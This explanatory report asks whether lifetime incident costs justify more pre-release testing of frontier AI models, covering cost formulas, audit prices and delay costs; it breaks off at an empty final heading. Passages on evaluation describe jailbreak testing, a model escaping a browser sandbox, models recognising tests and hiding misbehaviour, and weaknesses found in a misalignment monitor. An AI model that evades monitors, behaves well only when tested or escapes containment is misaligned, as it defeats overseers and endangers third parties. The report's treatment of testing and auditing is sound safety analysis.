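# Total cost of ownership for frontier AI models: do later incident costs justify more testing before release?

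## What is total cost of ownership, and what is being tested before a frontier model is released?

Total cost of ownership (TCO) is the full cost of buying, running, repairing and disposing of something. Companies use it to choose between machines, software and suppliers. It might also apply to a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Developers test these models before release, which takes money and time. If failures after release cost more than the tests that would have caught them, counting lifetime costs could justify more testing before release. No published study has done this calculation for a frontier model, though many of its parts exist.

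A printer shows how the method works. According to figures in Consumer Reports' *Printer Buying Guide*, a conventional inkjet costs about $100 and uses $70 of ink a year, for a total of $450 over five years. A tank printer, which the owner refills from bottles, costs $250 and uses $10 of ink a year, for a total of $300. The inkjet therefore costs 50% more over five years, despite its lower purchase price. The two totals are equal after two and a half years, so someone who will replace the printer after two would spend less on the inkjet. The comparison also depends on the ink estimates, which Consumer Reports bases on laboratory measurements and surveys of how much its members print. Ink use is easy to estimate because thousands of people have already owned printers.

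### Where the method comes from

Life-cycle costing, the older name for much the same thing, became a formal discipline in the United States in the 1960s, and Sherif (1981) credits the Department of Defense with driving it. *Life Cycle Costing in Equipment Procurement* (1965), which the department commissioned from the Logistics Management Institute, shows the problem the department faced. The law required officials to weigh "price and other factors", but since 1861 they had in practice gone by price almost alone. When a cheaper supplier won a contract, the equipment usually changed slightly, so parts no longer fitted and the military had to pay for new spares, manuals and training.

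The institute defined the life-cycle cost of equipment as everything the government spends on it, from the first staff time given to the idea until the last piece leaves the military's stores. The study already considered failure, quoting Robert Charles, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, who objected to saving $1,000 in a way that put a needed $100,000 system at risk. The institute admitted that the department had no accounting system that could collect the necessary figures, and that an analysis could sometimes cost more than it was worth. It still preferred a partial estimate to none.

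Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on computing, brought the method to office computers. Its model dates from 1987, according to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, and produced the famous estimate that a PC bought for $1,800 cost about $9,000 per user per year to own. In 1996 Gartner put the cost of owning a Windows 95 desktop at $10,000 a year, five times the purchase price according to CIO Australia's *Every Last Cent*. Most of the difference was the cost of staff. Bill Kirwin, who created the model, recalled in the TCO Alliance's *IT is undergoing seismic change as next-generation technologies drive digital business transformation* (2018) telling clients that when they opened the shipping boxes, "out come the computers, and an assortment of people", meaning the help desk, administrators, security staff and buyers. Gartner's *Total Cost of Ownership (TCO)* also counts losses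 that nobody invoices, such as the work that stops when a system is down.

Kirwin's revision of the model in the late 1990s matters more for AI. He told Computable that every risk causes costs, which depend on how often the risk is expected to occur. The new model priced the risks of downtime, lost data, security breaches and theft, business disruption, and legal liability. Gartner also listed too little testing before a system went live as one of the factors that raise the risk. The idea of counting incidents as a cost of ownership, and insufficient testing as one of their causes, is therefore about three decades old. Although Kirwin could draw on client companies and benchmark data, he conceded that some areas of any such model remain imprecise.

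The usual reference for total cost of ownership (TCO) in purchasing research is Lisa Ellram's *A Framework for Total Cost of Ownership* (1993). Ellram studied seven firms that already used the method and drew from them an eight-stage procedure for adopting it. She described the method's aim as finding the true cost of doing business with a supplier. In *Total Cost of Ownership in the Services Sector* (2006), Hurkens, van der Valk and Wynstra included quality by multiplying the share of defective items by the cost of a replacement and adding the result to the price. If 4% of a supplier's $100 windscreens are faulty and a replacement costs $150, each windscreen costs $106 on average. The extra $6 is an expected loss, which is a possible loss multiplied by its probability, and the lifetime cost of an AI incident takes the same form. Carglass, the windscreen company in their case study, could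 count its defects, but Hurkens and colleagues still name missing data as the main barrier to using TCO.

### Money later is worth less than money now

The printer sum treated a dollar of ink in year five as equal to a dollar at the till. Accountants do not. Money in hand today can earn a return in the meantime, so they shrink each future cost to its present value before adding it up, a step they call discounting. The formula in Kneifel and Webb (2025), in *Life Cycle Costing Manual for the Federal Energy Management Program*, is the standard one:

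PV = F / (1 + d)^t

Here F is the future amount, t is the number of years until it is due, and d is the yearly discount rate. At a rate of 5%, $100 due in five years has a present value of $100 / 1.05^5 = $78.35.

At the same 5% discount rate, with each year's ink paid for at the end of the year, the inkjet costs about $403 and the tank printer about $293. The tank printer is still cheaper, but by $110 instead of $150. Discounting shrinks its advantage because its extra cost comes at once and its savings come later. At discount rates above roughly 29%, the inkjet is cheaper. Testing before release is also paid for up front, while any savings come later, so discounting reduces the value of those savings relative to the cost of testing.

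A private firm sets its own discount rate. Kneifel and Webb tie it to the lowest return the investor would accept on an investment of equal risk and length, and note that it varies widely between investors. A company that expects 20% a year from its other projects would value avoiding a $100 loss five years from now at about $40 today. Governments use far lower rates. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) gives a British rate of 3.5% a year after inflation for most projects, which makes the same $100 worth about $84. Freeman and Groom's independent review for the Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), recommended 3%, and only 1.5% for projects that insure society against severe shocks, such as pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism. The Treasury has since said it will cut the general rate to 3%, WDEZ reported. Testing against the most dangerous uses of AI might qualify for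 the 1.5% rate, but a government department would have to argue for the exception.

Kneifel and Webb add a rule about what to leave out. Money already spent, a "sunk" cost, does not belong in a comparison, because no choice made now can bring it back. By the time a developer decides whether to test a finished model for another month, the bill for training it is sunk. However large that bill was, it is no argument for or against the extra month. (Retraining the model because of what the tests turned up would be a new cost, and would count.)

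### The life of a frontier model

The developer of a frontier model is the company that trains it and offers it to others. Training begins by fitting a very large neural network to text and other data, then continues by teaching the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The developer then evaluates the model and releases it. During operation, the developer runs the model for customers and watches for misuse and faults. It later updates the model and eventually retires it, and customers then have to move to another.

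The stages overlap. OpenAI had already judged that its model GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules when it ran the further evaluations that established the rating. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the rating, which requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The company released the model two days later, with a summary of its findings and protections in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

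The work continued after that. OpenAI's (2026) change log for Astra's system card, the document in which a developer reports its test results, has an entry for 22 September adding results on new versions of some evaluations. An entry a week later covers "dots", always-on agents that OpenAI built on the same model. Testing before release covers the model as it is at that time, but customers may soon be using it inside a product that did not exist then.

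Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards before release. To test abilities, developers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and let specialists probe the model freely. OpenAI did both with Astra, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. In one exercise, the model found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox, the isolated area meant to contain hostile code, and ran commands on the underlying computer.

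A model's capability does not determine how well it behaves. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic did not consider the model an advance on its most capable models, but still tested its overall risk in several areas. It rated the alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts against what people intend) as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Developers also assess a new model's safety by comparing it with earlier models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic bases part of its case for the model's safety on the findings that it is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed, and has no new worrying tendencies.

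Evaluators test safeguards by trying to get around them, for instance with "jailbreaks", prompts written to make a model drop its restrictions. OpenAI found Astra much harder to jailbreak than its predecessors. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, welcomes this but raises a concern about the behavioural results. A model could misbehave less often while getting better at hiding its misbehaviour, which would make good test scores less reliable.

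Testing can also create risks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to the company's increased uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving model behavior during cybersecurity evaluations. More testing therefore does not necessarily reduce risk if the test environment is not fully contained.

A test prevents harm only if someone acts on the result. Anthropic, for example, released one model in two forms because of how powerful it was. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Evaluation can save money later only through decisions like this one, or through a repair or a delay, so a developer that would release the same model in the same form whatever the tests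 found is paying for information it doesn't use.

Safety spending continues after release. OpenAI monitors its models for misaligned behaviour while they run, including inside the company, and says the computing cost is substantial. A front-loaded budget spends most of the safety money before release, leaving less for monitoring and repair afterwards. Front-loading is therefore justified only if it works better than spending the same money on monitoring the model in use.

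### Whose ledger?

The person who buys the printer also buys the ink, so the same person pays both the purchase price and the later costs. The same is true under the Logistics Management Institute's definition, which counts what the government pays, because the government was the buyer. A frontier model has no single owner in this sense, and at least three parties could each calculate its lifetime cost.

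The developer pays for training, testing, running and repairing the model, and for some of what goes wrong. It uses a commercial discount rate. It also loses profit and competitive position when a release is delayed.

A deployer is an organisation that uses the developer's model in its own product or work, such as a bank that uses one for customer service. It most closely resembles Gartner's original client. The TCO Alliance describes an enterprise that was moving its personnel software to a cloud service and at first compared only the price of the service with the cost of the old system. A fuller analysis included the costs of connecting the service to other software, changing procedures and employing support staff. A bank adopting an AI model faces similar costs, plus its own losses when the model fails. Those losses may depend on how thoroughly the developer tested the model, which the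 bank did not decide.

The public is an owner only in a loose sense. It includes people who never used the model but may be harmed by someone who did, and its total cost includes everyone's costs, including the developer's. Economists call this social cost and distinguish it from private cost, which here is what the developer itself pays. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital's losses are immediately part of the social cost, but they become a private cost of the developer only if a court, a contract or departing customers make it pay.

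The same month of testing can therefore be a bad investment for the developer and a good one for the public, so anyone claiming that testing "pays for itself" needs to specify whose costs they are counting. The calculation is the same whoever bears the costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is considering an extra $10 million of testing, and that a possible incident two years after release would cost $400 million. If the testing, and what the developer does about the findings, cuts the probability of that incident from 10% to 6%, it removes $16 million of expected loss. That is worth about $13 million today at a discount rate of 10%, so the testing is worthwhile. If the probability falls only to 8%, the saving is worth less than $7 million today and the testing loses money, even though the incident would be just as costly. A large possible loss is therefore not enough to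 make a TCO case for front-loading. The money spent early must remove a larger expected cost later, so the case depends on how much of that cost testing removes and who would have borne it.

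## Which costs belong on the ledger, and how are they added up?

Manufacturers have a standard way of sorting the costs of testing and failure, and it fits frontier models with a few adjustments. Armand Feigenbaum, an American quality engineer, described it in 1956. *Cost of Quality (COQ)*, a guide from the American Society for Quality, defines its four categories. Prevention costs cover work to stop faults from arising, such as staff training, and appraisal costs cover the search for faults through inspections and audits. The cost of dealing with a fault is an internal failure cost if the company finds the fault before the customer receives the product, and an external failure cost if it comes to light after delivery. For a glassmaker, scrapping a cracked windscreen is an internal failure cost, and replacing one in a customer's car is an external failure cost.

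Schiffauerova and Thomson (2006), in *A review of research on cost of quality models and best practices*, found that companies adopt this scheme more often than any other, although most quality programmes do not track such costs at all. A developer's costs would sort roughly like this:

| Category | Entries for a frontier model | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Filtering training data, training the model to behave safely | Before release |
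| Appraisal | Evaluations, outside testers, monitoring | Before and after release |
| Internal failure | Retraining or new safeguards for faults found in testing | Before release |
| External failure | Incident response, rollback to an older version, retraining, compensation, fines, lost customers | After release |

When a test prevents an incident, the developer still has to pay to retrain the model or build a safeguard, which reduces the savings from testing. The evaluation budget alone therefore understates the cost of evaluation.

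The line between internal and external failure is less clear for AI models than for factory products. A model that escapes from a test environment can damage a stranger's computers before any customer has used it. This is an internal failure by ASQ's definition, but the stranger can still sue, so it makes more sense to count it as an external failure.

An insurance premium pays for external failures in advance. Ordinary training, operation and retirement fall outside the scheme, because even a faultless model would incur them. Retirement also has costs. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app when GPT-5 came out, brought it back after some paying users complained, and retired it there the following February (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* commits the company to preserving the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.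 Record-keeping can also continue after a model is retired. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The lifetime cost formula

The calculation starts with one type of incident in one year. Its expected cost is the number of such incidents the developer expects, n, multiplied by the average loss from each, L. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer expects two data leaks a year at $3 million each, and sees a one-in-fifty chance each year of a disaster costing $1 billion. The leaks have an expected cost of $6 million a year and the disaster $20 million, so the total is $26 million. The developer discounts each year's total to its present value, adds up the years, and then adds the money it spends whether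 or not anything goes wrong:

C = T + E + O + Σ_t Σ_i [n_it(E) × L_i] / (1 + d)^t

C is the lifetime cost. T is the cost of training, including prevention. E is the cost of evaluation before release, including the repairs it leads to and the profit lost through delay. O is the present value of operation, monitoring and retirement. The two Σ signs mean "add up" over the years t and the incident types i, and d is the discount rate. The "(E)" after n means that the expected number of incidents depends on how much the developer spends on evaluation, as the case for front-loading requires.

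A developer deciding whether to test more can ignore T, which is already spent, and most of O, which is the same either way. Another dollar of evaluation is worth spending if it lowers the incident term by more than a dollar.

The formula leaves some things out. Evaluation can make incidents smaller as well as rarer, for example when the results lead a developer to release a model to a few trusted customers first. Monitoring also lowers the incident term. Tests can also cause accidents, so n does not necessarily fall with every extra dollar of E.

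Software engineers have worked out the link between testing and later costs in more detail. Wagner (2006), in *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, gives the expected future cost of the faults in a program as

Σ_i π_i × θ_i(t) × (v_i + f_i)

where π is the probability that fault i causes a failure in use, θ is the probability that testing misses it, and t is now the effort spent on testing. The cost of repairing the fault in the field is v, and f covers its other effects, such as compensation. If a fault has a 10% chance of causing a failure, testing misses it 40% of the time, and repair and compensation would come to $50 million, its expected cost is $2 million. If more testing cuts the chance of missing it to 20%, the expected cost falls to $1 million. But the developer is now 20 percentage points more likely to find the fault and pay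 for an early repair. If that repair costs $2 million, it adds $400,000 to the expected bill, which leaves a gain of $600,000 to set against the cost of the extra testing.

How θ changes with effort matters a great deal. Wagner suggests that it might fall quickly at first, then level off as testers run out of obvious things to try. It might instead follow an S-shape, falling little until testers have put in a certain amount of work. For some combinations of test and fault, it does not fall at all. For example, a tool that searches for known patterns will never find a fault outside them, however long it runs. Wagner had too little data to say which shapes are realistic.

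The model extends to several kinds of test. If two tests each miss a certain fault 40% of the time, and their misses are independent, the fault gets past both only 16% of the time. If the second test misses the fault whenever the first does, the figure stays at 40%, and the money spent on the second test buys no extra protection against that fault.

Wagner also assumes that engineers remove every fault they find, but concedes that this is often untrue. The assumption is even less accurate for neural networks, because developers usually can't delete a fault as they would a faulty line of code. They have to train the model to misbehave less often or add a filter, and some risk remains.

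### How long does a model live?

The formula adds up costs over a model's life, but the length of that life depends on what counts as its end. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for four months, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for February 2026, six months after release. Other companies' software could still use it after that, and OpenAI plans to end that access on 11 December 2026, 16 months after release.

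Anthropic's models have a similar gap. Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 each lasted 12 to 14 months, going by the dates in their technical names and the retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Claude Fable 5 will stay available until at least June 2027, although Anthropic has already released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

The four months are the right period for asking whether a model earned back its development cost. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate that OpenAI earned about $2 billion in those months after paying for the computing that ran its models, and that it had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before. They compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value quickly.

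Incidents can happen for as long as anyone uses the model, so the incident term should cover all 16 months, with each month weighted by use. Claims may arrive even later. At a discount rate of 20%, a $100 loss at the end of the 16 months has a present value of about $78, and a later settlement of the same size has a lower one. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot retire the model, so it has no obvious date to stop counting incident costs.

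A developer that releases a new model every few months has, in one respect, a weaker case for testing, because it pays for evaluation each time and each model has only a few months of heavy use in which an incident might occur. But faults can pass from one model to the next when the developer reuses training data and methods. Finding such a fault once may keep it out of several models, and a ledger that covers only the first model would leave out most of that benefit.

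### Tests and repairs shared by several models

Only some testing costs recur with every model. Wagner separates the cost of setting up a test from the cost of running it. A developer that builds a simulated company network to test hacking ability can reuse it on the next model, and a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons can protect several models at once.

Rules can also encourage developers to share safety work across models. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave the hypothetical example of a developer about to release large, medium and small models together. If the developer can show that the large model is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, the code requires very little further work on them. Most of the testing costs would then fall on the large model, though all three benefit.

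One common way to divide a shared cost is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. *IT Governance in Actor-Network Mode of Collaboration* (2016) explains that each participant's share is the cost it adds when it joins the group, averaged over every possible joining order. Suppose testing a large model alone would cost $10 million, testing a small one alone $6 million, and testing both $11 million. If the large model joins first, its share is $10 million and the small model's is $1 million. If the small model joins first, its share is $6 million and the large model's is $5 million. The average is $7.5 million for the large model and $3.5 million for the small one.

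The method has a strong claim to fairness. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) explains that it is the only rule that meets four reasonable conditions, including that the shares add up to the full bill and that a participant who adds no cost pays nothing. It can still mislead decision-makers. If also testing the small model would prevent $2 million of losses, the developer should do it, because the extra cost is only $1 million, but a manager who saw the $3.5 million charge might cancel the test.

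The error comes from confusing full cost with incremental cost. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a paper on running AI across many separate computers, defines the full cost of a service as including a share of equipment already bought, and the incremental cost as the cost of providing more of the service. It recommends reporting both and never mixing them in one comparison. For a frontier model, the full cost is the total cost of owning it, while the decision to run another test depends on the incremental cost.

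Another option is to keep one ledger for the whole company. Sevilla and colleagues found no clean way to assign research spending to GPT-5, partly because earlier models and failed experiments had contributed to it, so they counted everything OpenAI offered during those four months as a single bundle. A company-wide ledger would compare the total cost of testing with the total cost of incidents, without dividing either among models. But it could not show which model was worth testing more.

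### Counting a lost customer once

Lost sales are the easiest cost to count twice. Suppose an incident drives away customers who would have paid a developer $100 million. The developer loses less than that, because it no longer pays for the computing those customers would have used. At the gross margin of about 30% that Sevilla and colleagues estimate for OpenAI, the developer would lose roughly $30 million of profit. It would lose less if some of the customers moved to another of its models.

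The company's share price may also fall after the incident. Part of that fall reflects investors' estimate of the same lost profit and of any fines and compensation. An analyst can use either the fall in market value or the list of separate losses, but adding them together counts the same money twice. A separate "reputation" entry also counts money twice if it consists of the customers who left.

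Other entries overlap in less obvious ways:

- A developer that counts its insurance premium should count only the part of a loss that the insurer will not pay.
- If the sales forecast already assumes a later launch, the cost of delay is in the forecast and does not belong in E as well.
- Engineers who retrain a model after an incident may already appear in the operating budget. Only overtime, new staff or the other work they had to drop is an extra cost.

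Some cost categories overlap, which makes double counting easy. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists both review and rework among the costs of keeping an AI agent in service. When a reviewer spots an error and corrects it immediately, a company could record the time under either heading, so it needs a rule to avoid counting it twice.

### The nearest published schemes

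Several published formulas for the cost of AI leave out the cost of incidents. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) includes a measure, borrowed from the energy industry, that divides the cost of equipment, training and operation by the number of valid outputs. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) includes evaluation in its "Total Cost of Agent Ownership", but it adds the evaluation cost per interaction to the running cost for a whole month. An agent that handles 100,000 interactions a month at five cents each costs $5,000 to run. Four rounds of evaluation at $200 each should add $800, but under this formula they add less than a cent.

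Two schemes come closer. Huwyler (2025), in *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend*, proposes this calculation for an organisation that is thinking of adopting AI:

Risk-adjusted ROI = gross benefits + risk reduction benefits − risk increase costs − TCO

ROI stands for return on investment, but here it is a sum of money, not a rate of return. The organisation prices the risks by comparing its expected annual losses before and after adopting AI. Suppose a bank's loan officers make mistakes that cost $2 million a year. With AI, the mistakes might cost $500,000, but the bank might also face an expected $1 million a year in discrimination claims. Its total expected losses would then fall by $500,000 a year, to $1.5 million.

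The losses in Huwyler's scheme include repairs, regulatory penalties and damage to reputation, so they cover most of what a developer would enter under external failure. The scheme also makes double counting easy. Remediation is included both in the loss from an event and, as the repair of security flaws, in the TCO, which also includes higher insurance premiums. A careful user can keep these costs separate, but the formula does not require it.

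*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) defines a "Total Cost to Deliver" for teams that use AI agents to write software. It is the sum of nine costs: the model, the context supplied to it, its tools, the isolated computer it works on, automated tests, human review, security checks, rework and incidents. Bhati argues that a team that looks only at the model's price may choose a cheap model and then lose the savings on retries and corrections.

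Bhati also defines a "Verification Tax" as the cost of tests, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. A low figure may mean that the code is good or that the team skipped the tests, so Bhati advises against simply minimising it. Likewise, a developer's ratio of evaluation spending to training spending does not indicate safety unless the incident rate is also known.

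Both schemes are for users of AI. A user counts the losses in its own business, while a single fault can bring a developer claims from many customers at once. Huwyler compares AI with the old way of working, but a developer has to compare the same model with more and with less testing. Huwyler's formula can't be used for that comparison as it stands, because security testing and expected losses are separate entries with no link between them. Bhati comes nearer with a separate formula for choosing how to carry out a task, in which a plan's value is weighed against its cost, its expected losses from failure and the human attention it needs. The expected losses in that formula depend on the plan, just as n depends on E.

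Neither scheme gives numbers that a developer could rely on. Bhati deliberately gives no percentages for the nine costs. Huwyler gives some, but their sources are weak. The source for the advice to budget 15% to 25% of a model's development cost for yearly maintenance is a Gartner report on data quality. The claim that neglected maintenance can cut returns by 18% to 29% is attributed to IBM, but the reference list doesn't include IBM's research. Huwyler cites only "best practice" for the recommendation to reserve 10% to 15% of the AI operating budget for unforeseen problems. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent roughly $4 billion running its models during GPT-5's four months. Huwyler's rule would put the reserve for that period at $400 million to $600 million, without any evidence about incidents to support it.

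## What does testing a frontier model cost?

Testing a frontier model takes money, computing power and time. Outside testers' fees are small by the industry's standards. The cost of delay is harder to estimate, but a two-week wait can easily cost the developer more than the test that caused it.

### What outside testers charge

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts check developers' safety and security claims, with access to information that the companies keep confidential. They sort these audits into four levels according to how much confidence the result deserves, and give rough prices:

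| Level | Length and access | What auditors could catch | What they could miss | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months; deeper access to the model, internal records and staff interviews | Careless practices; cherry-picked test results | Long-running concealment; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
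| 3 | Years; full access to all models and to decisions as the company makes them | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; checks on the hardware and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues give these prices "with very high uncertainty". The top two levels were not available when they wrote in January 2026. They considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

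A level 1 audit costs $300,000 or more and gives a developer fairly weak assurance. The auditors might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They would have taken most of the company's statements at face value, and their conclusions would soon go out of date. The audit also covers only one system, so the developer would need another for its next model. Level 1 audits for three releases a year would cost $900,000 to $1.8 million. A level 2 audit starts at about that price and can cover several systems and the company's wider practices.

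Testers also have to run the model, and developers sometimes supply the computing. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models can act on their own, says AI companies have provided it with access and tokens, the units of text in which they sell usage. This costs the developer less than the list price if it has spare computing capacity. For example, at the 30% gross margin that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for OpenAI, usage that sells for $100,000 costs the developer about $70,000 to supply. If the tests displace paying customers, the developer loses the full $100,000.

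Some useful testing costs very little. METR's *Updates* describes an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring misaligned behaviour and found several. If each cost $500,000 a year to employ, an invented figure, the labour came to about $58,000. The exercise shows how much two skilled people can find when a company gives them access, but it tested a monitoring system rather than a new model, so it belongs under operation in the lifetime cost formula.

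### Who has a budget for this?

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. All of it would pay for about 70 level 2 audits at the starting price, but the money also has to fund research on autonomous abilities, work on monitoring, and investigations of incidents.

Testers are short of experienced evaluators as well as money. Someone at METR, quoted in *The situation we are in*, describes independent testers and developers' own safety teams as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of development. They struggle to build new tests fast enough, respond to developers' safety claims, and carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request. An experienced evaluator who spends a month on one model can't spend that month on another, and finding or training more evaluators takes time even with new funding.

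These figures are published prices for outside work. A developer's full evaluation budget would also include in-house testers, secure test environments, computing for internal tests, and the time of staff who answer auditors' questions. That spending is hard to separate from other research. For example, Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5, but their estimate has no separate entry for evaluation. The published prices are therefore a lower limit on E, the evaluation term in the lifetime cost formula, and may be far below its true value.

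Still, $5 million, a plausible price for a year of level 3 auditing, is only 0.1% of that $5 billion, and a level 1 audit is about 0.01%. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of 2 November, or about $1.3 billion a week. At that rate, it takes in $5 million in about 40 minutes. Audit prices are also small relative to capital spending, which Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to raise to as much as $205 billion in 2026, Fortune reported that October. But capital spending is a poor measure of one model's cost, because data centres last for years and serve many products.

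These comparisons make it unlikely that fees keep a leading developer from testing more. For METR, by contrast, $5 million is about 7% of what it raised in half a year. Whether a test is worth buying also depends on the losses it prevents.

### Why the bill is rising

Evaluators keep having to replace their tests. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that frontier models were scoring so highly on routine hacking tests that evaluators could no longer measure their abilities properly. Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, had built its own benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure what they could do. Larger and harder tests also use more computing power per run.

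The material for a test can be expensive too. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which the model has to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that to do this responsibly he would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices and a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Buying 40 flaws for a benchmark would therefore cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone had run a model on it. The benchmark might not last long, because once a software company discovers a flaw and publishes a fix, later models may learn about it in training, and it no longer tests whether they can find something new.

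One frontier AI company dismissed this concern, telling Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save EquiStamp the price of the flaws, but the model would be probing other people's computers, so the evaluation would look cheaper only because some of the risk had shifted to them.

Models have also become better at recognising tests, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass any number of them. Apollo Research, which tests models for behaviour such as deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that this increasingly affects "black-box" evaluations, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. It wants evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine the model's internal workings. In terms of Wagner's model of software testing, more black-box tests may do nothing to reduce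 the chance of missing this kind of fault.

Audits cost more when they require deeper access to the model. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, level 2 is the first level at which auditors use the model's internals to investigate whether it is hiding abilities, and prices there start at around $1 million. A developer that wants to be as confident about this year's model as it was about last year's may therefore have to move up a level. Brundage and colleagues think automation and spreading the cost of tools over several audits could reduce prices over time, but growing stakes may justify spending more on computing for each audit, which could cancel out the saving.

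### Days instead of weeks

Some testers told Axios that developers now give them days with a new model before release, instead of the weeks they used to get. They often have to share one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits the number of requests, so even a tester with plenty of money can use up the requests allowed.

The limit matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000. If the runs are independent, a tester who does 500 of them has a 39% chance of seeing it at least once. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 3,000 runs, which take six days at a limit of 500 runs a day. For a behaviour ten times as rare, the tester needs about 30,000 runs, which take two months. At an invented price of $20 a run, the cost rises from $60,000 to $600,000.

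A developer that raised the limit to 5,000 runs a day could finish the longer test in six days instead of 60. The test would use the same amount of computing in total, but the developer would have to set aside ten times as much capacity during those six days. Even if the bill is small, that capacity may be scarce, because the developer might need the same machines to prepare for a launch or train another model.

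Extra capacity can't shorten some kinds of testing. An expert who probes a model by hand uses the result of each attempt to decide what to try next, and auditors who interview staff have to wait until the staff are free. If a developer allows five days for this work, the testers have to leave some of it out.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says the testing windows are short because developers give access voluntarily. Testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they assess, he told Axios, so it is difficult for them to insist on two more weeks. The companies are racing to get new models to market, and the delay could be expensive for them.

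### What a delayed release costs

A developer can estimate the cost of delay, its lost profit and competitive position, with a rough formula:

cost of delay = weeks of delay × extra weekly revenue × gross margin + lasting losses

The extra weekly revenue is what the new model would have added to sales. Lasting losses are the later profits lost when customers move to a competitor during the delay and don't come back.

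Delaying a new model by a week would cost Anthropic far less than its $1.3 billion in weekly revenue, because customers can keep using and paying for the existing models. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, a week's delay loses about $130 million in sales, or about $39 million in profit at a 30% margin. If it would have raised revenue by only 2%, the lost profit is about $8 million. The 10% and 2% figures are invented, and Anthropic's margin may differ from the 30% estimated for OpenAI, but the loss is a small fraction of $1.3 billion under any plausible assumptions.

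A level 1 audit that delayed release by two weeks would cost at most $600,000 in fees but, on these assumptions, $16 million to $78 million in lost profit. A developer would therefore save more by making testing faster than by negotiating a lower fee. Even the smaller loss, $8 million a week, is more than $1 million a day, so the developer could pay an extra $1 million to finish one day sooner and still save money.

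Lasting losses are the least certain part of the formula. Most customers will probably wait if rivals have nothing better to offer, but some will leave if a rival releases a stronger model during the two weeks of testing. A company that rebuilds its software around the rival's model may stay with it for years. Two weeks of testing could therefore cost very different amounts depending on what competitors do, which the developer usually can't know when it sets its schedule.

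The loss can also repeat. If testing delays only the release, the developer loses two weeks of the new model's extra profit once. But if the engineers and computers used for testing can't start on the next model until the tests end, that model and later ones will also be two weeks late, until the developer makes up the time.

Testing doesn't have to delay a release. If evaluators finish before the model is otherwise ready, the developer pays their fees but loses no sales. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, is among those who want outside testing during training, but for safety reasons. He thinks a misaligned model can already do harm while its developer is training it or testing it internally. Earlier testing would also save time. Even a level 1 audit would give evaluators access to several versions of the model, so they could do much of the work on an early one. They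 would still need to check the final version, because further training can change how a model behaves.

A level 3 audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale would cost several million dollars a year, but auditors who were already inside the company and knew its systems might need much less time before each release. If the audit cost $5 million a year and prevented one week of delay, the developer would save money even at the lower estimate of $8 million a week. No developer can test this yet, because level 3 audits don't exist.

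### Anthropic's six-week delay

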